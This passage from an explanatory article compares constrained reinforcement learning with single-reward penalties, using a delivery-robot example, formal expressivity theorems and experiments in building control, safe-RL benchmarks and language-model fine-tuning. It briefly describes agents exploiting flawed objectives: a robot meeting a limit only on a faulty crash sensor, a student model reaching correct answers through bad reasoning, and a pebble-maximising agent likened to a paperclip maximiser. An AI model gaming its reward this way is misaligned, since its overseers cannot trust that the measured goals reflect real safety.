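Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that most networks in use do not meet their condition. These networks typically output the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance. A robot that draws its steering angle from a single bell curve can't split its trips evenly between a road on the left and a road on the right without sometimes driving toward the building between them.

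### When the cost is wrong

Every guarantee about a constraint applies only to the cost signal the designer supplied. The faulty bumper misses most crashes on the short route and records an average of only 0.5 per 1,000 trips there, so λ stays at zero and the robot takes that route every time. Its recorded crashes stay within the stated limit, but it actually crashes 10 times per 1,000 trips.

Many kinds of harm have no sensor to measure them. Low and Kumar (2025) observe in *TraCeS* that cost functions and limits are often unknown or hard to specify, because the designer would have to anticipate every unsafe behaviour. They instead train a model of safety on a small number of labelled examples. The model estimates how much each step contributed to making a run unsafe, which gives the agent a cost for every step. A designer can then impose a limit without writing a cost function, but the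 agent may still be dangerous in situations that the labelled examples did not cover.

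## Whether a single reward can replace a constraint, a risk attitude or a formula

The best multiplier for the delivery robot is 434. A designer who knew this could apparently drop the limit of 5 crashes per 1,000 trips, give the robot the reward r − 434c and run any ordinary learning algorithm. If this worked in general, the right multipliers would turn any constrained MDP into an ordinary one. Sutton's reward hypothesis, that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of one number, would also cover safety limits.

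### The right price leaves a tie

In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári (2020) calls this argument "seriously flawed". An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, and a learning algorithm may well return it, but that policy may not solve the constrained MDP.

The example in the essay has two states, left and right. On the left the agent can stay or move right, and on the right it can only stay. The discount factor is 0, so only the first step counts. There are two reward signals, and the average of the second must be at least 0. Staying on the left earns 0 on both signals and staying on the right earns 1 on both. Moving right earns 1 on the main signal but −1 on the second. If a run starts on the left with probability β, and the agent stays there with probability p, the averages are

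main signal: β(1 − p) + (1 − β)

second signal: −β(1 − p) + (1 − β)

The second is at least 0 when p ≥ (2β − 1)/β. The main signal falls as p rises, so for β above ½ the best choice is p = (2β − 1)/β. With β = 0.75, the agent should stay on the left two times out of three, which earns 0.5. Always staying earns only 0.25, and always moving breaks the limit.

Combining the signals with a multiplier λ gives a reward of 1 − λ for moving right and 0 for staying, so the agent always moves if λ is below 1 and never moves if λ is above 1. At λ = 1 every policy is optimal, including both the correct one and the one that always moves. The correct p also depends on where runs tend to start, whereas an ordinary MDP has a single policy that is best from every starting state.

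Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays at random, every strategy breaks even, so a player can't work out what to do from the opponent's strategy alone. Playing at random is still the right choice, because the opponent could exploit any other strategy. In a constrained MDP, the opponent chooses the multiplier, and the right policy is likewise one that the opponent can't exploit by changing it.

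The delivery robot has the same problem, because its two routes tie at k = 434. That multiplier is the best one for every limit between 1 and 10 crashes per 1,000 trips. The reward r − 434c would therefore be the same whether the owner allowed 3 crashes or 8, so it doesn't specify the owner's limit.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the right multiplier gives no information about what the agent should do. An agent moves between three regions, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ it must go to one of the other two, and from either of those it can stay or go back to R₀. It must spend at least a third of its time in R₁ and a third in R₂, and as much of the rest as possible in R₀. The solution is to toss a fair coin at every step, which gives each region a third of the time.

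With multipliers, a step in R₀ earns a reward of 1, a step in R₁ earns λ₁ and a step in R₂ earns λ₂. If both multipliers are below 1, the agent returns to R₀ on every second step, which leaves too little time for the other two regions. If one multiplier is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent goes to the corresponding region and stays there. If both are 1, every step earns the same reward, so every policy is optimal. A learning algorithm could therefore return an optimal policy that never visits R₂.

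Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that every solution of a constrained problem also maximises the combined reward at the best multiplier. If only one policy maximises that reward, it must be the solution, and the reward can replace the constraint. But if only random policies solve the constrained problem, there must be other maximisers that don't solve it, because some non-random policy also maximises the combined reward. A zero duality gap doesn't remove these extra maximisers.

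### When no coefficient works

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against fixed penalties throughout deep learning, not only in reinforcement learning. In their main example, the goal is to find the x between 0 and π/2 that minimizes cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit. For a limit of 0.6, the answer is x ≈ 0.64, where cos x is 0.8.

A designer who uses a penalty minimises cos x + c·sin x instead. For any c below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where the sine is 1 and breaks the limit. For any c above 1, it is at x = 0, where the sine is 0 but the cosine is at its maximum. At c = 1, both endpoints are minima. The Lagrange multiplier for this limit is 0.75, but at c = 0.75 the constrained optimum has a value of 1.25, which is the highest in the range and therefore the worst.

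In the cosine problem, no coefficient makes the right answer optimal. This differs from the tie in the monitoring problem, where some coefficient makes the right policy optimal but leaves other policies equally good.

The difference comes from randomisation. Suppose the limit applied only on average and the designer could choose x at random. Picking π/2 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise gives an average sine of 0.6 and an average cosine of 0.4, half the previous best, and this mixture is one of the optima at c = 1. Mixing fills in the dent in the trade-off curve. If an agent can use any random policy in a constrained MDP, the curve of best returns is therefore concave, and each point on it is optimal for some coefficient.

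This property fails if the owner doesn't want the robot to choose its route at random. Suppose there is also a middle route that gives 7 points and crashes 4 times per 1,000 trips, for an expected 6.97 points a trip. If the robot must always take the same route, this is the best one within the limit. But under a crash penalty k, the middle route beats the short route only when k is above 488 and the long route only when k is below 326, so no penalty makes it the best of the three.

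Szepesvári mentions good reasons to avoid random policies, including accountability, reproducibility and the difficulty of explaining to a customer that chance decided what they saw. But banning randomness makes the constrained problem much harder, and even checking whether any non-random policy meets the limits becomes NP-hard. The proof uses the problem of finding a tour through N cities, along one-way roads, that visits each city exactly once. The agent earns 1 point whenever it leaves its home city, so repeating a complete tour forever gives a discounted return of 1/(1 − γᴺ). A shorter loop earns more and never returning home earns less, so only a complete tour can meet two limits that fix the return at exactly this value. Nobody knows a fast way to decide whether such a tour exists.

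Neural networks lie somewhere between these cases, since many can represent only some random policies. Adjusting the coefficient during training doesn't necessarily help either. On the cosine problem, the plain Lagrangian method never settles, because for each fixed multiplier the best point is still at one end. Once Ramirez and colleagues damped the multiplier's updates, the method found the right answer at every limit they tried.

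### Tuning and accountability

Even when a suitable coefficient exists, finding it can take many attempts. Ramirez and colleagues trained a network that had to set at least half its parameters to zero. Searching for the coefficient by repeatedly halving the range took seven full training runs. In another test, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude, and none brought the average close to 70 per cent. The 14 smallest left it at 54 per cent or lower, and the six largest pushed it to 75 per cent or more.

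The Lagrangian method also has a number to tune, the step size of the multiplier, and 15 of the same 20 values reached the target. The resulting classifier was 84 per cent accurate, compared with 74 per cent for the fixed penalty that came closest to the target. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might well have found a good coefficient, but they argue that a bad coefficient changes the problem being solved, whereas a bad step size only makes training solve the right problem badly.

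They also argue that explicit constraints improve accountability, an advantage that would remain even if penalties took no effort to tune. Raising a stated limit from 5 crashes to 8 is a visible decision that somebody has to defend, whereas lowering a penalty coefficient can have the same effect and look like routine tuning. With a penalty, anyone can still measure the crash rate afterwards, but there is no stated limit to compare it with.

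Ramirez and colleagues limit this argument to non-negotiable requirements. They think a penalty may describe the problem better for a preference or a quantity without a clear threshold. They also accept that a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data but violate it on new data, although penalties have the same weakness.

Their criticism also doesn't cover penalties that apply only to the amount by which a solution exceeds the limit. These work well for the delivery robot. If the designer subtracts k times the excess of the average crash rate over 0.005, any k above 434 makes the right mixture of routes the single best policy. But the average crash rate is a property of the whole policy, so a reward for a single trip can depend on whether the robot crashed, but not on how often it crashes on average.

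### What a reward can rank

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a formal version of this observation in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. They treat a task as a ranking of all policies from worst to best, and a reward expresses the task only if it ranks every policy in the same order. They require more than the same best policy because training in a complex environment rarely finds that policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

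Suppose a designer uses some rule to rank policies by their expected returns on several reward signals. Skalse and Abate prove that, if the states, actions, transitions and discount stay the same, a single Markovian reward can reproduce the ranking only if a weighted sum of the signals also does. The proof represents each policy by its occupancy measure, and every expected return is a linear function of that measure. If the single reward's expected return depends only on the expected returns of the original signals, it must therefore be a weighted sum of them, up to a constant.

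This rules out constraints in all but trivial cases. The rule they study ranks every policy that meets the threshold above every policy that misses it. It orders the first group by reward and the second by how close each policy comes to the threshold. No single reward can express this ranking unless all policies meet the threshold, none exceeds it, or the two signals already rank policies identically. The delivery robot's owner, for example, ranks the mixture of routes above both the short route, which breaks the limit, and the long route, which earns less. But any reward gives the mixture a weighted average of the two routes' scores, which can't be higher than both.

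The second theorem concerns attitudes to risk. If two rewards share a discount factor of at least 0.5 and rank all conceivable runs in the same order, then one return equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. So no Markovian reward has a return equal to an exponential, logarithmic or quadratic utility of another reward's return, and a designer can't build caution into the reward by applying a nonlinear function to it at each step.

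The proof relies on the discount factor γ being at least 0.5. A run can then divide its total discounted weight between two kinds of step in any proportion by ordering them suitably, much as a string of binary digits can represent any fraction. This allows so many possible returns that only a straight-line relation keeps them all in order. Skalse and Abate don't know whether the condition is necessary, but designers almost always use a higher discount factor.

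The assumption of "all conceivable runs" matters because most of those runs are impossible in any particular environment. If each state can be reached in only one way, the state records the whole history, and a designer can transform the return however they like. The delivery robot's single trips are an extreme case. A reward of 1 − exp(−10β) for a short delivery, 1 − exp(−6β) for a long one and zero for a crash gives exactly the same ranking as exponential utility. These rewards stop working once a run contains two trips, because the utility of the total return isn't the sum of the trips' utilities.

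The third theorem covers requirements about what the agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". No single reward expresses such a requirement in every environment, unless the requirement doesn't really depend on what the agent could do. In any one environment, though, a designer can list the states from which return is impossible and penalise them. The agent can obey without ever returning, so its actions don't show whether it has obeyed. Linear temporal logic can't express the requirement either, since its formulas describe only what happens in a run. Such requirements could be useful for safety, because an agent that avoids places where things could quickly go wrong has some protection if its simulator underestimated the danger.

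### Seventeen ways to state an objective

A designer who finds a Markovian reward too limited might look for a formalism that can express everything the others can. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 formalisms and proved, for each of the 289 ordered pairs, whether the first is at least as expressive as the second. It is if it can produce every ranking of policies that the second can, in every finite environment.

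None of the 17 formalisms is the best practical choice overall. Five of them can each express a ranking that the other four can't: linear temporal logic, reward machines, long-run average rewards, rewards with an added term for how random the policy is, and "outer nonlinear" rewards, which apply a function to the expected return.

- A formula is either true or false of a run, so in an environment without randomness it can't put three non-random policies in strict order. An ordinary reward can.
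- Discounted rewards and reward machines change the score only slightly when the policy changes slightly. With temporal logic or long-run averages, the score can jump.
- A long-run average ignores anything that happens only near the start of a run. If the robot destroys its first parcel and then works perfectly for ever, its average is unaffected.
- An outer nonlinear reward can treat all policies that reach a goal with probability at least 0.5 as equally good. No score given to individual runs can do this, however complicated, because a score that favours the goal keeps rising with its probability.

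The fourth point applies to the owner's limit, which also concerns an average over runs. A reward machine gives the agent memory within a run, but no amount of that memory can express "at most 5 crashes per 1,000 trips on average" when each trip is a separate run.

Some languages near the top of the ranking can express a constraint. One of them scores a policy by any function of several expected returns, and it may need a separate reward signal for every combination of state, action and next state to reach its full power. Subramani and colleagues suspect that no method can optimise objectives in these languages in general. Strict priorities, where safety always comes first and reward only breaks ties, sometimes cannot be expressed by any system that gives each policy a single real number as its score.

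The comparison covers only policies that depend only on the current state. Subramani and colleagues expect many of their results, but not all, to hold for policies with memory. They did not assess how hard each language is to use.

### Which policies and preferences a reward can capture

Skalse and Abate's results are about whole rankings of policies. A reward can do much more if the designer cares only about the best policy. Skalse and Abate note in an appendix that, for any non-random policy that depends only on the current state, a reward of 0 for the action the policy chooses and −1 for every other action makes that policy optimal. But the designer has to know the policy already to write this reward. The construction also can't make a random policy the only best one, so it can't produce the delivery robot's mixture.

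*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives a more substantial reply. It treats a goal as a set of preferences between distributions of histories, and proves that a Markovian reward can represent them if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four are the classic axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

- completeness: the preferences cover every pair of distributions, if only with indifference;
- transitivity: there are no cycles;
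- independence: mixing two options with the same third option doesn't reverse their order;
- continuity: if one option is best and another worst, some mixture of them is exactly as good as any option in between.

The fifth axiom requires that adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step. This factor is the discount, which can vary from step to step in the theorem.

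Constraints violate independence. In the paper's example, an agent chooses left or right twice. Going left twice earns 1 on the main reward and −1 on a second reward, whose average must be at least 0. Going right then left earns the same, and going right twice earns 0 and 1. A coin toss between the last two averages 0.5 on the main reward and 0 on the second, so it meets the limit and is preferable to going left twice, which doesn't. If each option is then mixed half and half with going right twice, the coin toss averages 0.25 and 0.5, and going left twice averages 0.5 and 0. Both mixtures now meet the limit and the second earns more, so the preference has reversed. The delivery owner's preference reverses in the same way, since the short route is unacceptable alone but preferable if half of the robot's jobs carry no risk.

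One could call that irrational, because a crash does the same damage whatever happens on other days, so the owner should set a fixed penalty for each crash. That seems right if the figure of 5 was only a rough substitute for such a penalty. If the figure comes from a regulator or an insurer, the owner has no such penalty in mind. Subramani and colleagues ask whether the axioms exclude reasonable goals or the goals that break them are unreasonable, but they don't settle the question.

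The axioms also show that attitudes to risk are not all alike. For an undiscounted return G, let r₀ be the first reward and G′ the return after it. Then

1 − exp(−βG) = [1 − exp(−βr₀)] + exp(−βr₀)·[1 − exp(−βG′)]

This has the form of an ordinary recursion with a reward of 1 − exp(−βr) and a discount of exp(−βr), so exponential utility satisfies all five axioms as long as rewards are never negative. At β = 0.5, a 10-point delivery earns 0.993 and reduces the value of everything after it to 0.7 per cent. Skalse and Abate's theorem still holds because it covers only the case where both rewards have the same fixed discount.

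A variance penalty is harder to replace with a single reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* says that the agent that turns down a certain reward after a lucky coin toss violates the fifth axiom, and suggests adding information to the state. But a variance penalty also violates the independence axiom. With λ = 1, a certain return of 10 beats a certain 9. If each is mixed with an equal chance of getting nothing, the scores become −20 and −15.75, so the 9 is now better. Adding the reward collected so far to the state can make the best policy optimal under some ordinary reward, as Xia and Yu's method does once it has the right guess for the mean. It can't make an ordinary reward reproduce the penalty's whole ranking.

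### Putting the limit into the state

Researchers have turned formulas into rewards by adding extra state, with an automaton serving as memory. A constraint can be turned into a reward in a similar way if the agent operates in one long run and the state records where it stands relative to the constraint's limit.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add the multiplier λ to what the agent observes. During training, the agent learns what to do in every state for every value of λ, which is an ordinary learning problem. After training, the agent keeps updating λ by the Lagrangian method's rule. The delivery robot's nine-round cycle, a problem when training had to stop at some point, becomes the intended behaviour.

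They prove that the long-run averages meet every limit with probability 1, and that the expected average reward comes within a margin of the best, where the margin shrinks with the step size. The theorem requires bounded rewards, unbiased measurements and the existence of a policy that meets all the limits with room to spare. It doesn't guarantee that the policy at any given moment is good. In the monitoring problem, the agent switched between always leaving R₁ and always staying there. Neither policy solves the task alone, but over time the agent spent a third of its steps in R₁. In a larger test, with four regions to visit for between 5 and 20 per cent of the time, all 100 runs met the requirements.

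This reward still contains λ, so its weights change as the agent goes along. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, keep the reward fixed. Their state includes a running total z of past violations. For the delivery robot, z would rise by 0.995 after a crash and fall by 0.005 after a trip without one. The new reward for a step that changes the total from z to z′ is

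r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′)

where Φ is zero while z is at or below zero, then curves upwards and finally becomes a straight line. This looks like the harmless shaping of Ng and colleagues, and the intermediate terms cancel in the same way. But here the designer doesn't set the last potential to zero. A run that starts at z = 0 therefore earns its ordinary total minus Φ of the final z, which is a penalty for ending over the limit. For the robot, the slope of Φ has to be able to exceed 434, or breaking the limit would still pay.

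The result is an ordinary MDP with one fixed reward. Yu and colleagues prove that over T steps the lost reward and the total violation both grow in proportion to √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, so their averages per step shrink towards zero. They assume finitely many states and a known margin by which some policy can meet the limit. Their measure of violation lets safe stretches offset dangerous ones. They contrast their method with an earlier one by Sootla and colleagues, which gives an infinite penalty as soon as a safety budget runs out and is meant for limits that must hold on every run.

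So a single reward can replace a constraint if the designer can redesign the state, but this changes the task slightly. The original limit applies to an average over all the runs a policy might produce, while the new one applies to the record of a single robot. That robot must keep track of its history and drive differently after a bad month. An owner may well prefer this, but it wouldn't suit a fleet of robots that each make one trip and share no record.

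### "Reward is enough"

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton make the broader claim that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence and all its abilities. They imagine an agent that earns a point for every round pebble it collects and, to collect more, learns to understand tides, use tools and run a company. They also write that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of several objectives.

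Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley replied on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety. They agree about weighted combinations but point out that the best compromise may be one that no set of weights can produce. They also see the pebble collector as a warning, because an agent that will do anything for pebbles resembles the AI that turns the world into paper clips in a well-known thought experiment. They think that safety, law and social norms should be separate objectives.

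The two sides are partly answering different questions. A single reward might produce a very capable agent and still be unable to express the limits its owner wants. The theorems on expressiveness count against the reward hypothesis as a claim about goals, unless one accepts the five axioms as part of the definition of a goal, but they don't show that an agent trained on a single reward can't become intelligent.

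Vamplew and colleagues also consider non-linear rules, such as maximising one objective once another has reached a threshold. A designer can express such a rule as a single reward within an episode, but only by totalling each objective separately and giving the reward at the end, because an objective that has passed its threshold may fall below it again. The agent therefore has only one reward per episode to learn from.

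Their alternative is to give the agent each signal separately, with a rule for combining them, and let it learn how each action affects each objective. This requires more computation, and by their estimate such methods make up less than 1 per cent of reinforcement learning research, so the algorithms are less mature. The advantage is that the agent can reuse what it has learned when preferences change. If short deliveries become less valuable or the owner tightens the crash limit, a robot that has learned its earnings and its crashes separately can reuse both estimates, whereas one that has learned only the value of r − 434c can't separate them and has to learn on the road again.

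## What experiments comparing the approaches have found

The theorems compare the best policies under each objective. The policy that training produces also depends on the learning algorithm, the length of training and the numbers the designer picked. Experiments can measure these effects, but they compare a penalty with a constraint fairly only if the experimenters tuned the penalty as carefully as the constraint method.

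### Heating and cooling

In *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs*, Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) used a public challenge in which one controller must run the heating and cooling of many simulated buildings. The challenge's total loss is a weighted sum of discomfort (0.6), energy cost (0.2) and carbon emissions (0.2). The researchers treated comfort as the requirement, meaning every zone of a building should stay within its temperature band.

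They began with controllers that plan instead of learning. Every five minutes, such a controller uses a model of the building to predict the next temperatures and picks the cheapest action. The two versions tested differ only in how they handle each zone's temperature band. The first considers only actions that the model predicts will keep every zone in its band, and if there are none, it gets as close as it can. The second may leave the band, but adds a penalty w to the cost for each degree outside it.

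In theory they should agree once w exceeds the Lagrange multiplier, or shadow price. This penalty applies only to the excess over a limit, so it avoids the tie that penalizing every crash creates for the delivery robot. The table gives total loss per step in thousandths, so lower is better.

| Version | 30 training scenarios | 48 unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| w = 100,000 | 8.50 | 11.06 |
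| w = 10,000 | 8.48 | 11.49 |
| w = 3,000 | 9.14 | 52.97 |
| w = 1,000 | 142.2 | 630.9 |

A designer who tuned w on the training scenarios would choose 10,000, which performs 3.9 per cent worse than the hard limit on the unseen buildings. It is 11.6 per cent worse in Phoenix, but the two perform equally in Atlanta, Denver and Singapore. Tuning w, though over only four values, did not match the hard limit overall because the shadow price varies with the building and the climate. A very large w is safe everywhere, but it then has the same effect as the hard limit.

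The penalty can also be the better choice. On the training scenarios, lowering w from 10,000 to 3,000 added 1.47 units of discomfort and saved 0.22 units of weighted energy and carbon. Avoiding one unit of discomfort therefore uses about 0.15 units of weighted energy and carbon. Comfort has a weight of 0.6 in the challenge's scoring, so meeting the requirement improves the score. When Chen and colleagues rescored the same runs with a comfort weight below 0.15, a soft limit with a suitable w did better, by 28 per cent in the most extreme case. The hard limit is too strict for an owner who regards comfort as a preference with a known value.

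They then trained neural networks with three versions of PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The fixed-penalty version used the challenge's own score as the reward. In the Lagrangian version, a multiplier on the discomfort term started at 1 and rose whenever average discomfort exceeded a threshold. In the projection version, a program replaced each action with the nearest one that the building model predicted would keep the zone in its band. The table shows the loss on four test scenarios, again in thousandths, with the part due to discomfort in brackets.

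| Training steps | Fixed penalty | Lagrangian | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 92.3 (21.9) | 93.2 (21.3) | 61.4 (0.14) |
| 400,000 | 49.9 (5.7) | 46.6 (2.2) | 43.7 (0.10) |
| 1.2 million | 48.7 (10.1) | 37.8 (0.6) | 40.0 (0.12) |
| 3 million | 47.1 (21.2) | 28.0 (1.6) | 57.2 (0.13) |

Projection kept discomfort low from the start, but its energy use and emissions later got worse. Chen and colleagues don't know why. It may be because the algorithm credits the action the network proposed, although the building received a different one.

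With the fixed penalty, the network never learned to keep the buildings comfortable, even though the penalty's weight was about four times the shadow price. The best policy under that reward would have met the requirement, so the network failed to learn that policy. Chen and colleagues suspect that the signal was too weak, because all the zones of a building share one reward per step.

But they did not tune the fixed penalty for PPO, which stayed at the challenge's weight, while the multiplier reached 61 in one long run and 50 in the other. The multiplier kept climbing because training discomfort fell below the threshold only when the simulated building was almost empty. It therefore acted more like a penalty that grows throughout training than one that settles at the right level. A fixed penalty 30 or 50 times as large might have done as well, but they did not test one. They also had only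 three runs of each version up to 400,000 steps and two after that.

On the challenge's hidden test buildings, policies trained for 1.2 million steps scored 0.035 with the multiplier, 0.050 with projection and 0.059 with the fixed penalty. The planning controllers scored 0.012 with either a hard or a soft limit. Planning with a good model made more difference than how comfort was handled.

### Checks that stop unsafe actions

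The section on penalties mentioned experiments in which a separate check, not a penalty, kept the agent safe. The agent had to balance a simulated pendulum or steady a quadrotor drone that moves in a vertical plane. The experiments used five learning algorithms, with ten runs of each. The check either replaced an unsafe action with a safe one, projected it onto the nearest safe one, or masked unsafe actions so that the agent could never choose them.

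All the agents with a check stayed safe throughout training, while agents without one still broke the limits after they had finished learning. On the quadrotor, replacement earned the most reward on average and intervened least often. Projection did much worse than replacement unless the agent also lost some reward each time the check intervened. With that penalty, agents with either kind of check earned more than the average agent without one. A penalty might also have prevented the decline of the projected policies in the heating study, which had none, but this is untested.

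These experiments can't show whether a check is better than a well-chosen penalty, because the unprotected agents lost no reward for entering an unsafe state. The tasks were also small, with two and six state variables, and the check relied on a model with known bounds on the disturbances.

### Searching for the right weights

In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) wanted to control how characters behave in video games. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker at least 90 per cent of the time, staying off lava 99 per cent of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99 per cent of the time.

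They first tried fixed penalties, with seven possible weights for each requirement, ranging from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. They trained one agent for every combination of weights.

| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met them and solved the task |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Several |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which reports the same search, gives two reasons. Each added requirement multiplies the number of combinations and leaves fewer acceptable policies to find.

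The alternative was to state the percentages as limits and use the Lagrangian method to set the weights. This worked for each requirement on its own. With five requirements at once, the agent met them all but never learned to reach the goal. Roy and colleagues solved this by adding a sixth limit, which required the agent to succeed in 99 per cent of runs, and using that limit's multiplier to strengthen the main reward while success was too rare. The agent then met every requirement and reached the goal.

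The comparison was uneven. Each penalty run lasted 3 million steps, against 10 million for the agents with five requirements. The penalty runs also had no counterpart to the success limit, which the Lagrangian method needed. Some of the 343 combinations might have worked with longer training or a larger reward for reaching the goal, and a finer grid might have included a good combination. But the full search used about a billion steps, a hundred times as many as one constrained run. A designer who knows the percentages but not the weights has good reason to prefer the constraints.

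Roy and colleagues also tested what happens when a limit is impossible to meet. For the first 7.5 million steps, they required the agent never to touch the ground, and then they replaced this limit with a feasible one. An ordinary multiplier kept growing under the impossible limit, and training collapsed and did not recover after the switch. When they rescaled the weights to always add up to 1, training stayed stable.

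### Benchmark scores

Researchers usually compare constraint methods on shared sets of simulated tasks. Ray, Achiam and Amodei released an early set, Safety Gym, in 2019. Belouadah and colleagues cite that work as evidence that simple methods can match or beat those that solve a more complicated problem at every update, and say that such findings encouraged the use of Lagrangian methods. The 2019 scores are now mainly of historical interest.

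Belouadah and colleagues ran their own test on nine tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a newer collection. In five, a simulated robot must move forward without going too fast, and in the other four it must reach goals without entering unsafe areas. They trained each method five times and required the average cost per run to stay at or below 25.

Their method, CSPO, met the limit on all nine tasks. PPO with an ordinary Lagrange multiplier met it on five, and its average cost on the other four was between 25.5 and 30.5. IPO, a penalty method whose penalty rises steeply as the cost approaches the limit, exceeded the limit on eight tasks. EPO, a penalty method that uses a separate network to adjust the penalty, met the limit on eight tasks and exceeded it by 0.2 on the ninth, but it earned less reward than PPO with the ordinary multiplier on seven.

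These penalties differ from the fixed penalty per crash that the delivery robot's designer chose, because both methods start from the stated limit of 25. The benchmark therefore compares ways of enforcing an explicit limit and provides little evidence about implicit encoding. CSPO's designers also ran the benchmark themselves, and they set the strength of its correction to 0.85 for the speed tasks and 0.3 for the navigation tasks. CSPO's lead in reward over the next-best method was often smaller than the uncertainty between runs. On HalfCheetah, an older method called FOCOPS met the limit and achieved a reward of 2,871, compared with 2,008 for CSPO.

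### Helpfulness and harm in language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. The model is the policy, the text so far is the state, and each new word or piece of a word is an action. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer people will choose.

Designers want answers that are both helpful and harmless, but these aims can conflict, since a refusal may be harmless but is rarely helpful. According to *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026), the usual practice is to combine such aims into a single reward. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead trains one network to learn a reward R for helpfulness and another to learn a cost C for harmfulness. Training then maximises the average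 reward subject to a limit on the average cost, and the Lagrangian method sets the weight on harm.

This limit, like the delivery owner's, applies to an average, so many harmless answers can offset a few very harmful ones. The harm being averaged is also only a network's estimate.

### Weighting rewards or advantages

Many developers now fine-tune language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers. The algorithm scores each answer relative to the rest of its group,

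advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely.

If there is both a reward and a cost, the designer can combine them before or after standardising. Weighting rewards means computing r − λc for each answer and then standardising the result. Weighting advantages means standardising the reward and the cost separately, then subtracting λ times the standardised cost from the standardised reward.

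The results differ because a signal that varies more within the group has more influence when the designer weights rewards. Suppose the reward has a standard deviation of 0.1 and one answer in ten breaks a rule, which gives the cost a standard deviation of 0.3. With equal weights, the cost counts three times as much as the reward, or five times as much if half the answers break the rule. When the designer weights advantages instead, equal weights give the two signals equal influence in both cases.

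Girgis and colleagues also blame the shared denominator, because changing one multiplier alters the standard deviation that divides every term. Within a single group, however, this rescales the whole update without changing the balance between the terms, so it can shift the balance only between groups. Weighting advantages also has a side effect, because dividing by the cost's standard deviation changes the penalty for each violation, which is about 3.3λ when one answer in ten breaks the rule and 2λ when half do. As Girgis and colleagues acknowledge, the algorithm no longer maximises exactly r − λc.

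Girgis and colleagues compared both versions in a small grid world where the agent had to avoid lava and keep its battery charged, with a limit of 1 per cent on each kind of violation. Weighting rewards pushed both rates almost to zero and kept them there. Weighting advantages, which they prefer, let both rates rise towards the level that the designer had allowed and gave more consistent results across five runs.

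Their larger test used a model with 3 billion parameters that plans the next four seconds of driving from a traffic scene. The limits required it to avoid causing a collision, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each in 99 per cent of scenes. The table gives results for difficult real scenes, and the best possible value is 1.

| Training | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Progress | Overall score |
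|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Equal fixed weights on rewards | 0.891 | 0.625 | 0.968 | 0.445 |
| Equal fixed weights on advantages | 0.908 | 0.661 | 0.954 | 0.490 |
| Informed fixed weights on rewards | 0.887 | 0.643 | 0.967 | 0.463 |
| Informed fixed weights on advantages | 0.932 | 0.765 | 0.890 | 0.623 |
| Adaptive multipliers on rewards | 0.955 | 0.887 | 0.868 | 0.743 |
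| Adaptive multipliers on advantages | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.796 | 0.774 |
| PPO with adaptive multipliers | 0.986 | 0.891 | 0.721 | 0.737 |

All four fixed-weight versions made more progress along the route than the model had before reinforcement learning, but they left the road and caused collisions more often. The adaptive versions did better on safety and overall.

However, Girgis and colleagues tried only two sets of fixed weights. They chose the "informed" set based on the original model's behaviour, without searching for a better one. It put 0.8 on the drivable area, where that model was weakest, and 0.1 on collisions. The multipliers could change during training. In the advantage version, they first gave more weight to the drivable area, then shifted towards collisions at around step 2,500 as collisions became more frequent. Fixed weights can't adjust to the agent's changing weaknesses,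 but testing two sets doesn't show how well the best fixed weights would do.

None of the adaptive versions met all its limits on these scenes. The best overall caused a collision in 4.3 per cent of them, above the limit of 1 per cent, and in 14.7 per cent of artificial scenes that started from a disturbed position. PPO with multipliers caused the fewest collisions in both tests, at 1.4 and 10.5 per cent, but made less progress.

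Girgis and colleagues also trained models on school mathematics problems. The reward favoured short answers, and the limits required correct answers in the right format. With 7 billion parameters, the model with adaptive multipliers on advantages answered 88.7 per cent correctly, about the same as PPO with multipliers at 89.1 per cent. GDPO, which combines several rewards without such limits, reached 76.8 per cent with answers half as long. The test shows how pursuing an easy objective such as brevity can make a model worse at meeting a requirement, though it does not measure harm.

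### An average penalty against a worst-case limit

A small language model (the student) can learn mathematics from a larger one (the teacher). If the student earns reward only for the correct final answer, it may find bad reasoning that happens to produce that answer. In one example from *The Weakest Link*, a student calculates 4.76 per cent and then rounds it to the correct answer of 5.

The usual remedy subtracts a penalty for straying from what the teacher would write. *The Weakest Link* instead sets a limit at every point in the answer. The average of −ln(p) over the words so far, where p is the probability the teacher gives each word, must not exceed d. With d = −ln(1/4), the geometric mean of p over those words must be at least 1/4.

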